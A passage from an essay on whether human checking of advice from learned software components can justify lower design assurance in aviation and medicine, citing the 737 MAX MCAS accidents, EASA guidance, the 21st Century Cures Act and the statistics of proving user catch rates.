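A developer might argue that a learned component needs less assurance because a person checks its advice. The FAA already accepts a version of this argument in its circular on airliners. Developers can take credit for the crew's response to a failure if it requires no exceptional skill and does not jeopardise other safety tasks. This can make the failure less severe, which can lower the design assurance level.

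The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such credit can go wrong. A single faulty sensor could make its MCAS software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing classed unintended activation as a major hazard, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that the sensor fault would trigger. The crews in two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died. MCAS was conventional software, so the same mistake is possible with any system that relies on human checking.

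EASA wants the amount of assurance for learned components to depend on both the risk and how much people rely on the output. In its September 2026 paper, it says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the expected human role is realistic. EASA may exempt tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the exemption would not apply, and the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

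Full verification can remove much of a tool's benefit. If software looks for cracks in photographs of an engine and an inspector must still examine every photograph, the software may catch cracks the inspector misses, but it saves little work. If the inspector examines only the photographs the software marks, the work is faster, but nobody checks for cracks the software missed.

American law gives explanations more credit in medicine. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Doctors who are able to review the advice may still miss its errors.

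Large credits are hard to justify. The ceilings for catastrophic and hazardous failures differ by a factor of 100, so users would have to catch 99% of dangerous errors to make up the difference. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 independent trials in which the software gave wrong advice and users caught the error every time. All eight helicopter pilots avoided the bad weather, but at the same confidence level that result supports a catch rate of only about 69% or more, and the danger they faced was easy to see.

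A smaller credit is more plausible for slow decisions that users can check against separate information. For example, a pilot has time to compare an altitude recommended by the Collins adviser with the weather, the traffic and the flight plan. But the adviser is already a level D function, so its assurance requirements can't be reduced much further.
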